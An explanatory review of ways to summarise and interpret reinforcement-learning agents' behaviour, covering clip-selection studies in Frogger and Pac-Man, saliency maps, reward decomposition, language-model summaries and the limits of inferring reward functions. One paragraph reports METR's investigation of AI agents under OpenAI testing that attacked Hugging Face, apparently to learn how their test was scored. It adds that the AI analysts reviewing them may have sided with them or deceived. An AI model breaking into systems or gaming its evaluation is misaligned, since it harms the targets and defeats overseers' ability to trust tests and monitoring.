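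The researchers recruited 82 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded five who answered at most two of five questions about the rules correctly or finished in under six minutes, which left 77. Each person saw six of the 11 methods, chosen at random, and for each method watched videos of all three agents side by side. Between 36 and 50 people judged each method. The videos hid the score, level and remaining lives. The instructions called the agents "players" because the researchers wanted viewers to think the players were people.

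After each set of videos, viewers answered the same questions. They marked the regions (river, grass strip, road or bottom row) where each player normally spent more time and those where it needed more practice. They then rated from 1 to 5 the statements that the player could reach advanced levels and that it needed help to be better at the game, and said how confident they were.

To score the answers, Sequeira and Gervasio compared them with the agents' records over the 2,000 test games:

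| Question | What counted as the truth |
|---|---|
| Where does it spend its time? | Share of game time in each region |
| Where does it need practice? | Deaths in each region, not counting lives lost by running out of moves |
| Can it reach advanced levels? | Mean level reached |
| Does it need help? | Mean number of lives lost per game |

### How accurate the viewers were

The main measure of error is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the viewers' answers and the truth. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they are as different as possible. In the next table, the practice columns show how well viewers identified the regions where each agent needed practice. The level and help columns show how well they compared the three agents.

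| Clips | Practice: optimised | Practice: high-vision | Practice: fear-water | Level | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
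| Maxima and minima | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each kind | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Clips of only bad moments (minima) made the agents look too much alike. People who saw them underestimated the optimised agent and thought the fear-water agent's limitations were similar to those of the other two. Clips of only good moments (maxima) gave a fair idea of which agent needed most help, but misled viewers about the high-vision agent's weaknesses. Its maxima, like those of the optimised agent, were mostly positions on a log facing a lilypad, but the high-vision agent spent most of its time on the road. Viewers' ratings of how far this agent could get were much closer to its record after they saw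 minima than after they saw maxima.

Mixing frequent with infrequent moments worked well for most questions. People who saw only frequent moments judged the agents' relative levels almost perfectly but misjudged how much help they needed, while the reverse was true for people who saw only infrequent moments. People who saw two clips of each kind made only small errors on both questions. The mixture was also the best or nearly the best way to show where each agent needed practice. It was worse at showing where the fear-water agent spent its time, with a divergence of 0.50, compared with 0.07 for frequent moments alone.

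The single sequence did fairly well, particularly in comparing the agents with one another. Viewers were also most confident after watching it.

People were least confident after seeing one clip of every kind, and they underestimated how far the agents could get. Sequeira and Gervasio think the mixture confused viewers, and that the estimates were low because half the clips showed rare or uncertain moments. Viewers weren't told what kind of moment each clip showed, and the researchers suggest adding short descriptions. However, when people judged where the agents spent their time, this method had the second-lowest average error of the 11 methods.

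The table makes these comparisons look firmer than they are. The researchers found that the choice of clips significantly changed people's answers to many of the questions, but they did not test whether one method was significantly more accurate than another. They also left out randomly chosen clips and HIGHLIGHTS clips, so the experiment can't show that any of the 11 methods is better than either.

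### The agent that avoided the river

The fear-water agent is the most relevant to the question of what an agent aims for, because its fault was in its reward function. Sequeira and Gervasio designed it to represent a case where a developer has set the rewards badly. It could cross the road and avoid cars, but it would not jump onto the logs. In 2,000 games it never died in the river and never reached a lilypad.

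A rough calculation shows how the penalty could make refusing to cross the right choice for the agent. Suppose a frog that tries to cross the river reaches a lilypad with probability q and otherwise drowns. Ignoring smaller rewards and later events, the expected reward for trying is 5,000q − 10,000(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above two-thirds. With the standard penalty of 200, it is positive if q is above about 4%. An agent that would succeed half the time should therefore cross under the standard reward function and refuse under the altered one, even if its skill at jumping is the same.

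Refusing to go forward did not keep the agent safe, because the frog can't stay still in this version of the game. The agent had to keep moving along the grass or back towards the traffic, and it lost all three lives in every game to cars or to the limit on moves.

According to Sequeira and Gervasio, the clips made viewers think this agent needed equal practice in all regions, when its real difficulty was getting onto the logs. No method of selecting clips corrected this. The researchers explain that the agent's behaviour was too limited to produce very different kinds of clips.

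A developer who mistakenly concluded that the agent needs practice might train it further, but more training with the same penalty would probably just reinforce its avoidance of the river. The remedy is to change the penalty. An agent that fails repeatedly can easily look incompetent when it may be doing what its reward function favours.

However, the study gives only limited evidence that people make this mistake. The questions were all about time, practice, level and help, so a viewer who noticed that the frog was avoiding the water could not report it. The closest available answer was to tick "river" under practice. Tests that ask viewers directly for the agent's goal, like the one by Towers and colleagues, do not have this problem.

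The scoring of the practice question makes the result even harder to interpret. It counted deaths by region, and the fear-water agent had no deaths in the river, so a viewer who correctly saw the river as the source of the trouble would have scored worse than one who blamed the road. The high error for this agent in the table therefore does not measure how badly people understood it. A similar problem affects the ratings of level and help, which Sequeira and Gervasio also compared separately with each agent's record. For the fear-water agent, the distance was 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 with every kind of clip. Its games all ended at level 1 with three lives lost, so its record had no spread, and almost any spread of human ratings would be very far from it.

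The experiment also does not show that the penalty alone caused the agent's behaviour, because the researchers changed its starting Q-values too. The other two agents started with a value of 5,000 for every action, which encouraged them to explore because each untried action looked as good as reaching a lilypad. The researchers started the fear-water agent at 0 to make it less likely to find the lilypads by exploring. If it had started at 5,000, it might have learned to cross despite the penalty.

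HIGHLIGHTS would probably have selected the riverbank, because the agent's estimate for jumping into the water was far below its estimates for the other moves. Selecting moments by the gap between the best and second-best estimates would probably have missed it. A viewer shown the right clip would see the frog turn back from the water, but would still have to decide whether it was unable to cross or chose not to.

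Sequeira and Gervasio came closer to finding the fault with another analysis, which they did not show to viewers. It compares the agent's maxima with the designer's list of goals and reports any maximum that is not on the list. In Frogger, the designer would expect every maximum to be a position facing a lilypad. The optimised and high-vision agents had no unexpected maxima, while all three of the fear-water agent's maxima were unexpected. The state it valued most was at the edge of the screen, with water ahead and a car behind.

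This check can show that an agent has learned to value the wrong things, but not why. An agent with the standard reward function could fail the check in the same way if it had never come across a lilypad.

### Extension to deep reinforcement learning

The Frogger agents saw only the nearest object in each of four directions, so they repeatedly met the same states and could count their visits. An agent that learns from images with a neural network may never see exactly the same state twice. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the counts with five scores calculated from the agent's networks at each step. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IxDRL*, added two more, stochasticity and familiarity. Each score is designed to run from −1 to 1.

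| Score | What a high score means | How they calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The agent expects a lot of reward from here | V(s), rescaled |
| Confidence | The policy strongly favours one action | 1 − 2ξ, with ξ taken from the policy's own probabilities |
| Goal conduciveness | The agent's prospects are improving fast | Slope of V over the last few steps |
| Incongruity | The last step turned out better than expected | Reward plus discounted new value, minus old value |
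| Riskiness | A wrong action could do great harm | Best minus worst Q-value, or a substitute based on action probabilities |
| Stochasticity | The same action could have very different results | Spread of the predicted future rewards |
| Familiarity | The agent knows what will happen next | Agreement among several models trained to predict the next state |

Familiarity serves the same purpose as the visit counts. Confidence reverses the earlier measure of evenness, so four equally likely actions give −1, while a policy that takes one action 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time gives 0.76.

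Some agents don't provide the data that every score needs. The agent in the 2022 experiment had no Q-values, so the researchers calculated riskiness from the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely actions. That gap measures how strongly the policy prefers an action rather than how bad a mistake would be. In practice, the riskiness score was nearly the same as the confidence score, and in one group of games both averaged 0.36.

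The 2022 experiment used a battle in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent had to destroy an enemy command centre, and could gain tanks or aircraft by capturing other buildings on the way. It destroyed the command centre in 36% of 1,000 recorded games, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in 39%. Sequeira and colleagues sorted the games into seven groups using only the five scores, then watched videos from each group. They found that the agent used any aircraft it gained to destroy the command centre, but mostly left tanks to wander, and its confidence was low when it had them. Sorting the games by the scores had separated a strength from a weakness that the overall success rate would have hidden.

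The 2023 paper also covers two simpler tasks. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, grouping the recordings by score again separated good play from bad. In one group, the agent had cleared both sides of the wall, so the ball got behind it and destroyed the bricks from above. In another, the agent kept losing a life in exactly the same way near the bottom right of the screen. The standard statistical criterion favoured 14 groups, but the researchers used five because these were easier to illustrate.

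The other task, controlling a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, shows that low confidence need not be a weakness. The agent performed very well, yet its average confidence was only −0.8. Its confidence in controlling the foot rose as it prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot makes little difference. Huang and colleagues relied on the same fact when they trained policies to act randomly wherever the choice of action doesn't matter. A developer who treated every moment of low confidence as a fault would waste time on many harmless ones.

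Neither paper tested whether people understand an agent better with these scores. Both describe their experiments as a necessary first step before such a test, and *IxDRL* is meant for specialists who design agents. A person still has to work out what a score means. In one StarCraft game, the agent's confidence in using its aircraft, normally high, suddenly dropped. The replay showed that the aircraft had turned away from the command centre while the ground units attacked enemy infantry. The researchers concluded that the aircraft had been "forced" to help, and suggested guiding the agent or changing its reward function so that ground units would not fight when it had aircraft. But the reward function already rewarded destroying enemy units as well as taking the command centre. We can't tell from the drop in confidence whether the agent was handling its aircraft badly or pursuing a reward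 its designers had given it.

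## Presenting the examples as animations and text

Once a method has selected which states to show, a designer can present them as plain video clips, clips with a coloured overlay, still pictures with bar charts, or a paragraph of text. Researchers have compared several of these forms in experiments, but have relied mostly on their own judgement for smaller decisions, such as how long a clip should last.

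### Making the clips

A clip has to be long enough for the viewer to see what the agent is responding to. Amir and Amir showed 40 states per clip in their version of Pac-Man. Huber and colleagues showed 21, the important state and the ten on either side of it. Their agents chose an action every four frames and the video ran at 30 frames per second, so a clip lasted about three seconds. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), the first version of *From Actions to Words*, set the context to only five steps, because a good agent in its grid world finishes in about 20 steps.

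The researchers in each study chose a clip length to suit their game, and none of them compared short clips with longer versions of the same clips. The closest test is Sequeira and Gervasio's single sequence of up to 80 steps, which left viewers more confident than any set of short clips did. But that sequence also showed different moments, so its length may not be the reason.

The steps after the important moment are especially useful to a viewer who wants to know what the agent is trying to achieve. If Pac-Man turns away from a row of pellets and catches a ghost 15 moves later, a clip that ends after ten moves will show him leaving the pellets but not catching the ghost. A clip with a fixed number of steps will sometimes end before the reward that made the moment important.

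Clips from different games also need a visible break between them, or Pac-Man will seem to jump across the maze. Huber and colleagues put one second of black screen between clips, an idea they took from the fades in Sequeira and Gervasio's videos. Viewers can then see where each clip starts and ends, but not which moment in it caused the algorithm to select that clip.

The Atari game does not draw every object in every frame, so the video flickered, and viewers in a pilot study complained. Huber and colleagues therefore gave each pixel the brighter of its values in the current and previous frames. This greatly reduced the flicker, although red pellets sometimes showed through blue ghosts.

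They also blacked out the on-screen score, as other researchers had done, so that viewers would have to judge the agent by its play. That makes sense in an experiment, but a developer choosing between two agents has no reason to ignore their scores. However, a visible score could mislead someone trying to work out an agent's aims. One of Huber and colleagues' agents received a reward only for power pellets. When it ate a ghost, the on-screen score would have risen by at least 200 points, but the agent would have received no reward.

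The order of the clips could also affect what viewers conclude, for instance if they give most weight to the first clip. Huber and colleagues and Septon and colleagues both randomised the order of the agents, but neither group compared different orders of clips for the same agent. In part of Septon and colleagues' experiment, viewers set the order themselves by choosing from a list of scenarios.

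A caption could tell viewers why the algorithm selected a clip, as Sequeira and Gervasio suggested after their mixed clips seemed to confuse people, or how often such a moment occurs, as Amir and Amir recommended. The summaries of robot teams in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) list the three most common plans from 100 simulated runs, with the likelihood of each. However, the display used for comparison also gave likelihoods, so the experiment does not show how much this information helped.

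### Selection and saliency maps in Pac-Man

When Huber and colleagues compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with random ones in Pac-Man, they also tested adding a saliency map, a green overlay marking the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's decision. For each kind of clip, one group saw plain video and another saw video with the map. Each of the four groups had 33 or 34 people. The researchers made ten different random summaries so that the results wouldn't depend on a single unusually good or bad one.

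Huber and colleagues computed the map by starting from the Q-value of the agent's chosen action and working backwards through the neural network, dividing that value among the neurons that had contributed to it. Suppose a neuron's share is 10, and three neurons in the layer below contributed 6, 2 and −3 to its output. A standard rule ignores the negative contribution and divides the 10 in proportion to the other two, giving 7.5 and 2.5. In Pac-Man, this rule highlights a large part of the maze. They therefore used a stricter rule, which gives the whole 10 to the largest contributor, in most of the layers that process the image. The resulting maps mostly highlight the area around Pac-Man.

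Participants chose the better player, picked the objects that mattered most to each agent from a list, and described each agent's strategy in their own words. The list contained Pac-Man, ordinary pellets, power pellets, ghosts, blue ghosts (which Pac-Man can eat) and cherries.

Two of the researchers chose the correct answers before the study began. Each correct object added a point, and each wrong one subtracted a point or half a point. For the power-pellet agent, someone who picked power pellets, Pac-Man and cherries would score 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

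| Task | Random clips | Random clips with map | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the important objects (average score) | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Choosing the better player (share correct) | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

The choice of clips had a strong effect on the object task, with or without the map. Adding the map hardly changed the score for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and with random clips the average was lower. The map seemed to help people choose the better player from random clips, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. On the written descriptions of strategy, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips averaged 2.13 with the map and 1.50 without it, a difference that was also not quite significant.

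Viewers of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips also named the agent's particular goal more often in their written descriptions. One participant wrote, "Pacman wanted those ghosts!" The saliency maps mainly helped people notice that the agent paid attention to the area around Pac-Man, which all three agents did despite their different reward functions. A saliency map can therefore show accurately what an agent attends to but give little help in working out its goal.

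Huber and colleagues suggest several reasons why the maps didn't help more. A moving overlay is hard to follow, and on average participants mentioned it in fewer than a third of their explanations of their answers. Some pilot participants took an agent's widely spread attention as a sign of skill, when the agent had not yet learned what to attend to.

The researchers also checked whether the maps depended on what the network had learned, by replacing its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. The maps changed, but they depended too little on the final layers, which turn the processed image into a value for each action. The map for going left could therefore look much like the map for going right, in which case it would not help a viewer understand why the agent chose one over the other.

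People who had studied AI may be better at reading the maps. In the comparison task, participants with that background who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips averaged 2.5 correct answers out of three with the map and 1.6 without it. But the two groups had only four and five people, so this is at most a reason to run a larger study.

### Splitting the expected reward by source

Reward decomposition shows what kinds of reward an agent expects from an action. It divides the Q-value into parts, one for each source of reward c:

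Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction, and his Q-values have four parts:

| Source of reward | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pellets | 30 | 12 |
| Power pellets | 5 | 8 |
| Ghosts | 10 | 38 |
| Dying | −5 | −12 |
| Total | 40 | 46 |

The totals show only that the agent slightly prefers to go right. The parts show that it expects 28 more from ghosts by going right, which outweighs the loss of 18 from pellets and the greater risk of dying. A bar chart of these numbers shows viewers the trade-off, so they don't have to infer it from several clips.

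The agent has to learn the parts separately. Septon and colleagues used a neural network with lower layers shared by all the sources of reward and a separate output for each. The agent adds up the outputs and takes the action with the highest total. They checked on a simulated highway that an agent built this way earned about as much reward as an ordinary one.

The bars are reliable only if the estimates behind them are. Septon and colleagues update the estimate for each source of reward separately. If the estimate for pellets assumes that Pac-Man will pursue pellets from now on, and the estimate for ghosts assumes that he will pursue ghosts, the total will be more than he can earn, because he can't do both at once.

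Reward decomposition requires access to the agent's internals, which recordings of its behaviour do not provide. Even someone who has the neural network can't read the parts of the reward directly from it if its designers trained it to predict only the total. The designers also choose the categories. If they had put ghosts and power pellets into one category, the chart could not show which of the two attracted the agent.

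Huber and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Anderson and colleagues that tested both kinds of explanation. Reward decomposition significantly improved people's understanding of an agent, while the benefit of saliency maps narrowly missed significance. Septon and colleagues therefore repeated the four-group design with bar charts in place of saliency maps. They ran it twice, with 159 people for Pac-Man and 127 for the highway, where they trained four agents on different rewards:

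| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Driving in the right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

All four agents lost 3 points for crashing, which also ended the run. Participants saw eight moments for each agent and ranked its priorities two at a time, for example driving fast against driving in the right-hand lane.

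The bar charts helped people in both environments. When people had the charts, selecting the moments with HIGHLIGHTS rather than at random made no significant overall difference. HIGHLIGHTS may still have helped with agents whose priorities were close together. For Fast and Furious, people who saw charts were right 55% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS moments and 44% with random ones, but the margins of error overlap, so this advantage is uncertain. People who saw video without charts were right 26% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS and 18% with random clips.

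The charts did little to help people understand the Pac-Man agent that prioritised ghosts. Its bars for ghosts and pellets were close in height. With charts of HIGHLIGHTS moments, 31% of people ranked ghosts above ordinary pellets, compared with 30% of those who saw only video. A tall bar means that the agent expects a lot of total reward from a source, either because each item is valuable or because there are many items.

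Two features of the design make the benefit of the charts harder to judge. First, people with charts saw still images, because a chart applies to a single moment, while the others saw video, so the groups differed in more than the charts. Second, in Pac-Man, the researchers worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the charts display. They acknowledge that reward decomposition may have been too well suited to the task. That can't fully explain the result on the highway, where the priorities followed from the rewards in the table.

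### Written summaries of a team of agents

A clip that follows one robot may leave out how a whole team divides up its work. Boggess and colleagues summarise teams in which each agent has its own policy and sees only the squares near it. For each simulated run, their method builds a diagram in four steps:

1. It lists the tasks each agent completed, in order, using the agent's rewards and the changes in its state to tell when it completed one.
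2. It draws one point for each task and labels it with the agents that took part.
3. It draws an arrow from each task to the next one on the same agent's list.
4. It removes any arrow between two tasks that a longer route already connects.

Suppose robot 1 puts out fire A, robot 2 puts out fire B, and the two then rescue a victim together. Robot 3 puts out fire C. The diagram has arrows from fires A and B to the rescue, but none to or from fire C. The robots have no shared clock, so the records do not show whether fire C was out before the rescue.

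The method keeps this uncertainty in its text answers. To explain when robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim, it looks for the shortest set of conditions that separates the rescue from the other points in the diagrams. It puts these conditions into a fixed template, with "must" for those whose order is known and "may" for the rest. For example, the answer might be that fires A and B must be out and that fire C may need to be out.

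Boggess and colleagues prove that a diagram shows all of an agent's tasks in the correct order. A diagram of a single run therefore can't contain an invented event if the method has identified the tasks correctly. The proof does not cover the sentences about many runs. In those sentences, "must" is stronger than the evidence supports, because a team may always put out fire A first without needing to.

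Careful wording about uncertainty can also make an explanation useless. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answers to "when" questions contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones. Choosing a typical run to show can be difficult too. The researchers suggest showing the most frequent diagram, but in their largest search-and-rescue setting, all 100 runs produced different diagrams.

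Twenty people tested the summaries, which consisted of a table of which robots did which tasks and a list of rules about the order of the tasks. For comparison, the same people used a set of flowcharts, one for each robot. They answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly with the summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts. In a second study of 21 people, the "must" and "may" answers helped more than answers that gave only certain conditions. Participants were mostly in their early twenties and were recruited through university mailing lists. The summary questions covered which robots do what, how likely it is and in what order. Participants did not have to work out what the robots were rewarded for, and the method itself uses the rewards to identify the tasks.

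### Summaries written by a language model

A language model can describe patterns that nobody listed in advance, whereas a template is limited to the kinds of fact its designer planned for. But the model can also describe patterns that aren't there. Admoni and colleagues tested this language-model approach on seven agents in small grid worlds, where an agent might have to find a key and unlock a door.

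The researchers recorded 50 episodes of each agent. A rule-based program translated every observation and action into words, such as "turn left", and the researchers gave the text to GPT-4 Turbo together with the reward the agent had collected so far. The prompt also described the environment and the agent's task. The model wrote ten summaries. To choose one, the researchers converted each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning, calculated the average of the ten lists, and chose the summary whose list was fifth closest to the average. The summaries nearest the average tended to be vague, and those furthest from it tended to dwell on details.

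The summaries included some patterns that a viewer might take a while to notice. According to its summary, an agent that could see only a small area around itself followed the wall on its right. Another agent chose its actions at random. The model described its behaviour as unstructured, rather than inventing a strategy for it, and added that the agent picked up keys and dropped them again.

Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning checked the model's summaries of the other six agents. Each watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote a summary, which the researchers compared point by point with the model's. A match counted as 1 and a partial match as 0.5. On average, the model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points. The students then judged the points that only the model had made. Counting those they accepted, 82% of the model's points were correct by the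 same scoring.

All three students who checked one of the agents rejected a claim that it often "checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". Admoni and colleagues treat the claim as a possible invention. The agent had no action for checking a wall, so neither the video nor the captions could show this behaviour directly.

This check probably missed some errors. The students had seen two minutes of play, while the model had records of 50 episodes, so they may have accepted plausible claims that they couldn't verify or rejected true ones that they hadn't seen. A more direct check would count how often each described pattern occurs in the records. Admoni and colleagues did something like this for one number. A summary gave an agent's usual episode length as 15 to 25 steps, and the measured average was about 20.

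They also compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, with 192 participants. After watching two minutes of an agent's play, 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding its overall behaviour. Participants then matched a summary, either text or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, to one of three short videos of different agents. They did better than chance with both kinds of summary, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two for any of the three agents. The text did make people more confident about one agent, which could see only a small area.

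Some participants preferred the text because they thought it explained why the agent acted as it did. One believed it revealed the agent's code. But the model had no access to the agent's neural network, and the prompt already described the task. According to the summary, an agent that had to open a red door before a blue one did so to increase its reward. That may be true, but the model could have taken this aim from the task description rather than from the agent's behaviour.

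The records of an agent built on a language model are already text, including its written reasoning, but there can be far too much for people to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber-security tasks. METR had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-fragments long. OpenAI had found the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and a larger, overlapping set by searching for agents that used a shared message board. METR used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the material and pick out a few excerpts for people to inspect. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated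 by" a wish to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. It warns that its AI agents often took on the point of view of the agents they were reading about, which may have made the selected excerpts too charitable, and that it could not rule out deliberate deception in the analysis.

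## Why behaviour alone does not determine the reward function

Well-chosen clips show what the agent did in those situations. Working out its reward function from them is harder, and better clips can't fully solve the problem, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced inverse reinforcement learning as a formal problem and described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

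Any behaviour is optimal under at least one reward function, the one that gives 0 for every action in every state. All policies earn the same total under that function.

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition that defines the set when rewards depend only on the state:

Σ P(s′|s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a

Here π(s) is the action the policy takes in s, P gives the probability of each next state s′, and V(s′) is the total future reward the agent expects from s′. In every state, the agent's own action must lead to at least as much expected future reward as any other action. The reward for the current state does not appear because the agent receives it whatever it does next. Each inequality rules out some reward functions, but a whole region of them usually satisfies all the inequalities.

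The *behavioural equivalence class* of a policy is the set of all reward functions under which that policy is optimal. These functions can differ in which other policies they make optimal. For example, the zero function makes every policy optimal, while a function that rewards only one route makes few policies optimal.

### A corridor with a coin

Suppose a corridor has five cells. An agent starts in cell 1 and moves one cell left or right at each step. Moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. A coin lies in cell 5, and the episode ends when the agent gets there. The discount factor is 0.9. A clip shows the agent reaching cell 5 in four moves.

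The straight walk is the best policy whether the agent receives 10 for the coin, 10 for reaching cell 5, or −1 for every step. With 10 for the coin, the reward comes on the fourth move, so the total from cell 1 is 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29. Turning back once adds two moves and reduces the total to 5.90. With −1 per step, the total is −3.44 for the straight walk and −4.69 for the longer route.

In this corridor, the reward for the coin and the reward for cell 5 have the same value for every possible move. An observer could never tell the two rewards apart by watching the agent here, and would have to move the coin.

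The reward of −1 per step works only because the agent can end the episode. If every episode had the same length, the agent would lose the same amount whatever it did. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring how people choose routes and activities, states that adding a constant to every reward is harmless only when the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. If the corridor agent received 10 for the coin and an extra 1 for every step, it would earn 10.73 by walking straight to the coin and 10 by wandering for ever, so it would still fetch the coin. With an extra 2 for every step, it would earn 14.17 by walking straight there and 20 by wandering, so it would never fetch the coin.

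### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a way to change the reward for almost every move without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

One natural potential in the corridor is minus the distance to cell 5. The potentials of the five cells are then −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. Moving from cell 1 to cell 2 adds 0.9 × (−3) + 4, or 1.3. The next three moves add 1.2, 1.1 and 1. Discounting these amounts and adding them up gives

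1.3 + 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.81 × 1.1 + 0.729 × 1 = 4

Any other complete route from cell 1 also gains 4. The sum adds the potential of each cell along the way when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves, and after discounting the two terms cancel. That leaves only the start, which contributes 4, and the end, which contributes nothing because its potential is 0. Since every route gains the same amount, the best route does not change.

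| Reward function | Rewards on the straight walk | Total for the straight walk | Total after turning back once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for the coin | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 7.29 | 5.90 |
| 10 for reaching cell 5 | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 7.29 | 5.90 |
| −1 per step | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −3.44 | −4.69 |
| 10 for the coin, with shaping | 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 11 | 11.29 | 9.90 |

The potential must be 0 wherever an episode ends. If cell 5 had a potential of −20, the agent would lose more by finishing than it gained from the coin, so it would put off finishing for as long as it could.

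Reward functions that look quite different can also differ only by scale and shaping. Scaling the coin reward to 90% and giving cells 1 to 4 a potential of 10 and cell 5 a potential of 0 turns it into the reward of −1 per step. Each move within the corridor then earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the last move earns 9 − 10 = −1. A person would probably describe an agent with the coin reward as collecting coins and an agent with the step reward as hurrying to get out, but the two rewards are equivalent in this corridor up to scale and shaping.

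Shaping can also change which clips are selected, depending on the method. It shifts the Q-values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, so the gap between the best and worst actions doesn't change, and HIGHLIGHTS would choose the same moments with or without shaping. But the high points in V(s) that Sequeira and Gervasio use can change. Without shaping, the value rises from 7.29 in cell 1 to 10 in cell 4. With shaping, it falls from 11.29 to 11, and the start of the corridor becomes a high point.

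Ng and colleagues also proved that scaling and shaping are the only changes to a reward function that leave the agent's behaviour the same in every environment. In one particular environment, many other changes may also leave it the same. For example, a reward function that subtracts 1 for each move left and gives nothing for moves right also produces the straight walk here, although no combination of scaling and shaping turns it into the coin reward.

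### What each kind of evidence can settle

How much of the reward function an observer can recover depends on what the observer knows and what kind of agent is being observed. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works this out for several kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data and a known environment.

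| What the observer knows | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The agent's exact Q-values | How the reward for an action is divided among its chance outcomes |
| The exact probability of every action in every state, for an agent that makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | The same, plus potential shaping |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
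| The trajectories of an optimal agent | The same, plus almost everything about states it never visits |

Exact Q-values reveal the most about the reward function, because an observer can calculate the reward for a move by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the move's Q-value. For the unshaped coin reward, moving right in cell 2 has a Q-value of 8.1 and cell 3 has a value of 9, so the reward is 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0. With shaping, the same calculation gives 1.2. Someone who makes a summary with HIGHLIGHTS often has estimates of these numbers, but the viewer doesn't. Even exact Q-values would not show whether the final reward of 10 was for the coin or for the cell.

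Chance outcomes add another ambiguity, because different rewards can have the same average. Suppose a door opens on half of all attempts. A reward of 10 only when it opens averages 5 per attempt, so it gives the agent the same Q-values as a reward of 5 for every attempt. If somebody repairs the door so that it always opens, an attempt is worth 10 under the first reward but still 5 under the second.

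An agent's mistakes can help distinguish reward functions. Many methods assume that the agent is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning it chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1 and a reward of 10 for the coin, such an agent would move the wrong way on about 33% of its visits to cell 1 and 13% of its visits to cell 4, where turning back loses more reward. If its only reward were −1 for each move left, it would move the wrong way 27% of the time in both cells. The exact frequencies would therefore distinguish these two reward functions, but they would never distinguish a reward of −1 per step from a reward of 9 for the coin, because those differ only by shaping.

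An optimal agent makes no such mistakes. If it also chooses at random among equally good actions, an observer can at least rule out the zero reward, because under that reward all actions are equally good and the agent would act entirely at random. If the agent always breaks ties in the same way, the observer can't rule out the zero reward either.

An optimal agent's behaviour places almost no constraint on the rewards in states it never visits. Suppose a side room opens off cell 2, and entering it ends the episode. From cell 2, going on to the coin is worth 8.1, so the agent will walk past the room if the reward for entering is below 8.1. The clip would look the same whether that reward was 8 or −1,000. A viewer therefore can't tell whether the reward function penalises entering the room or merely offers less than 8.1 for it.

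Knowing how much reward the agent earned would narrow down the possible reward functions. Skalse and colleagues show that exact totals for complete episodes rule out any shaping that changes those totals. In the corridor, a total of 7.29 would rule out both the reward of −1 per step and the distance-based shaping, but an observer still couldn't tell how the reward was spread along the route. In most experiments on policy summaries, the researchers hid the score from viewers.

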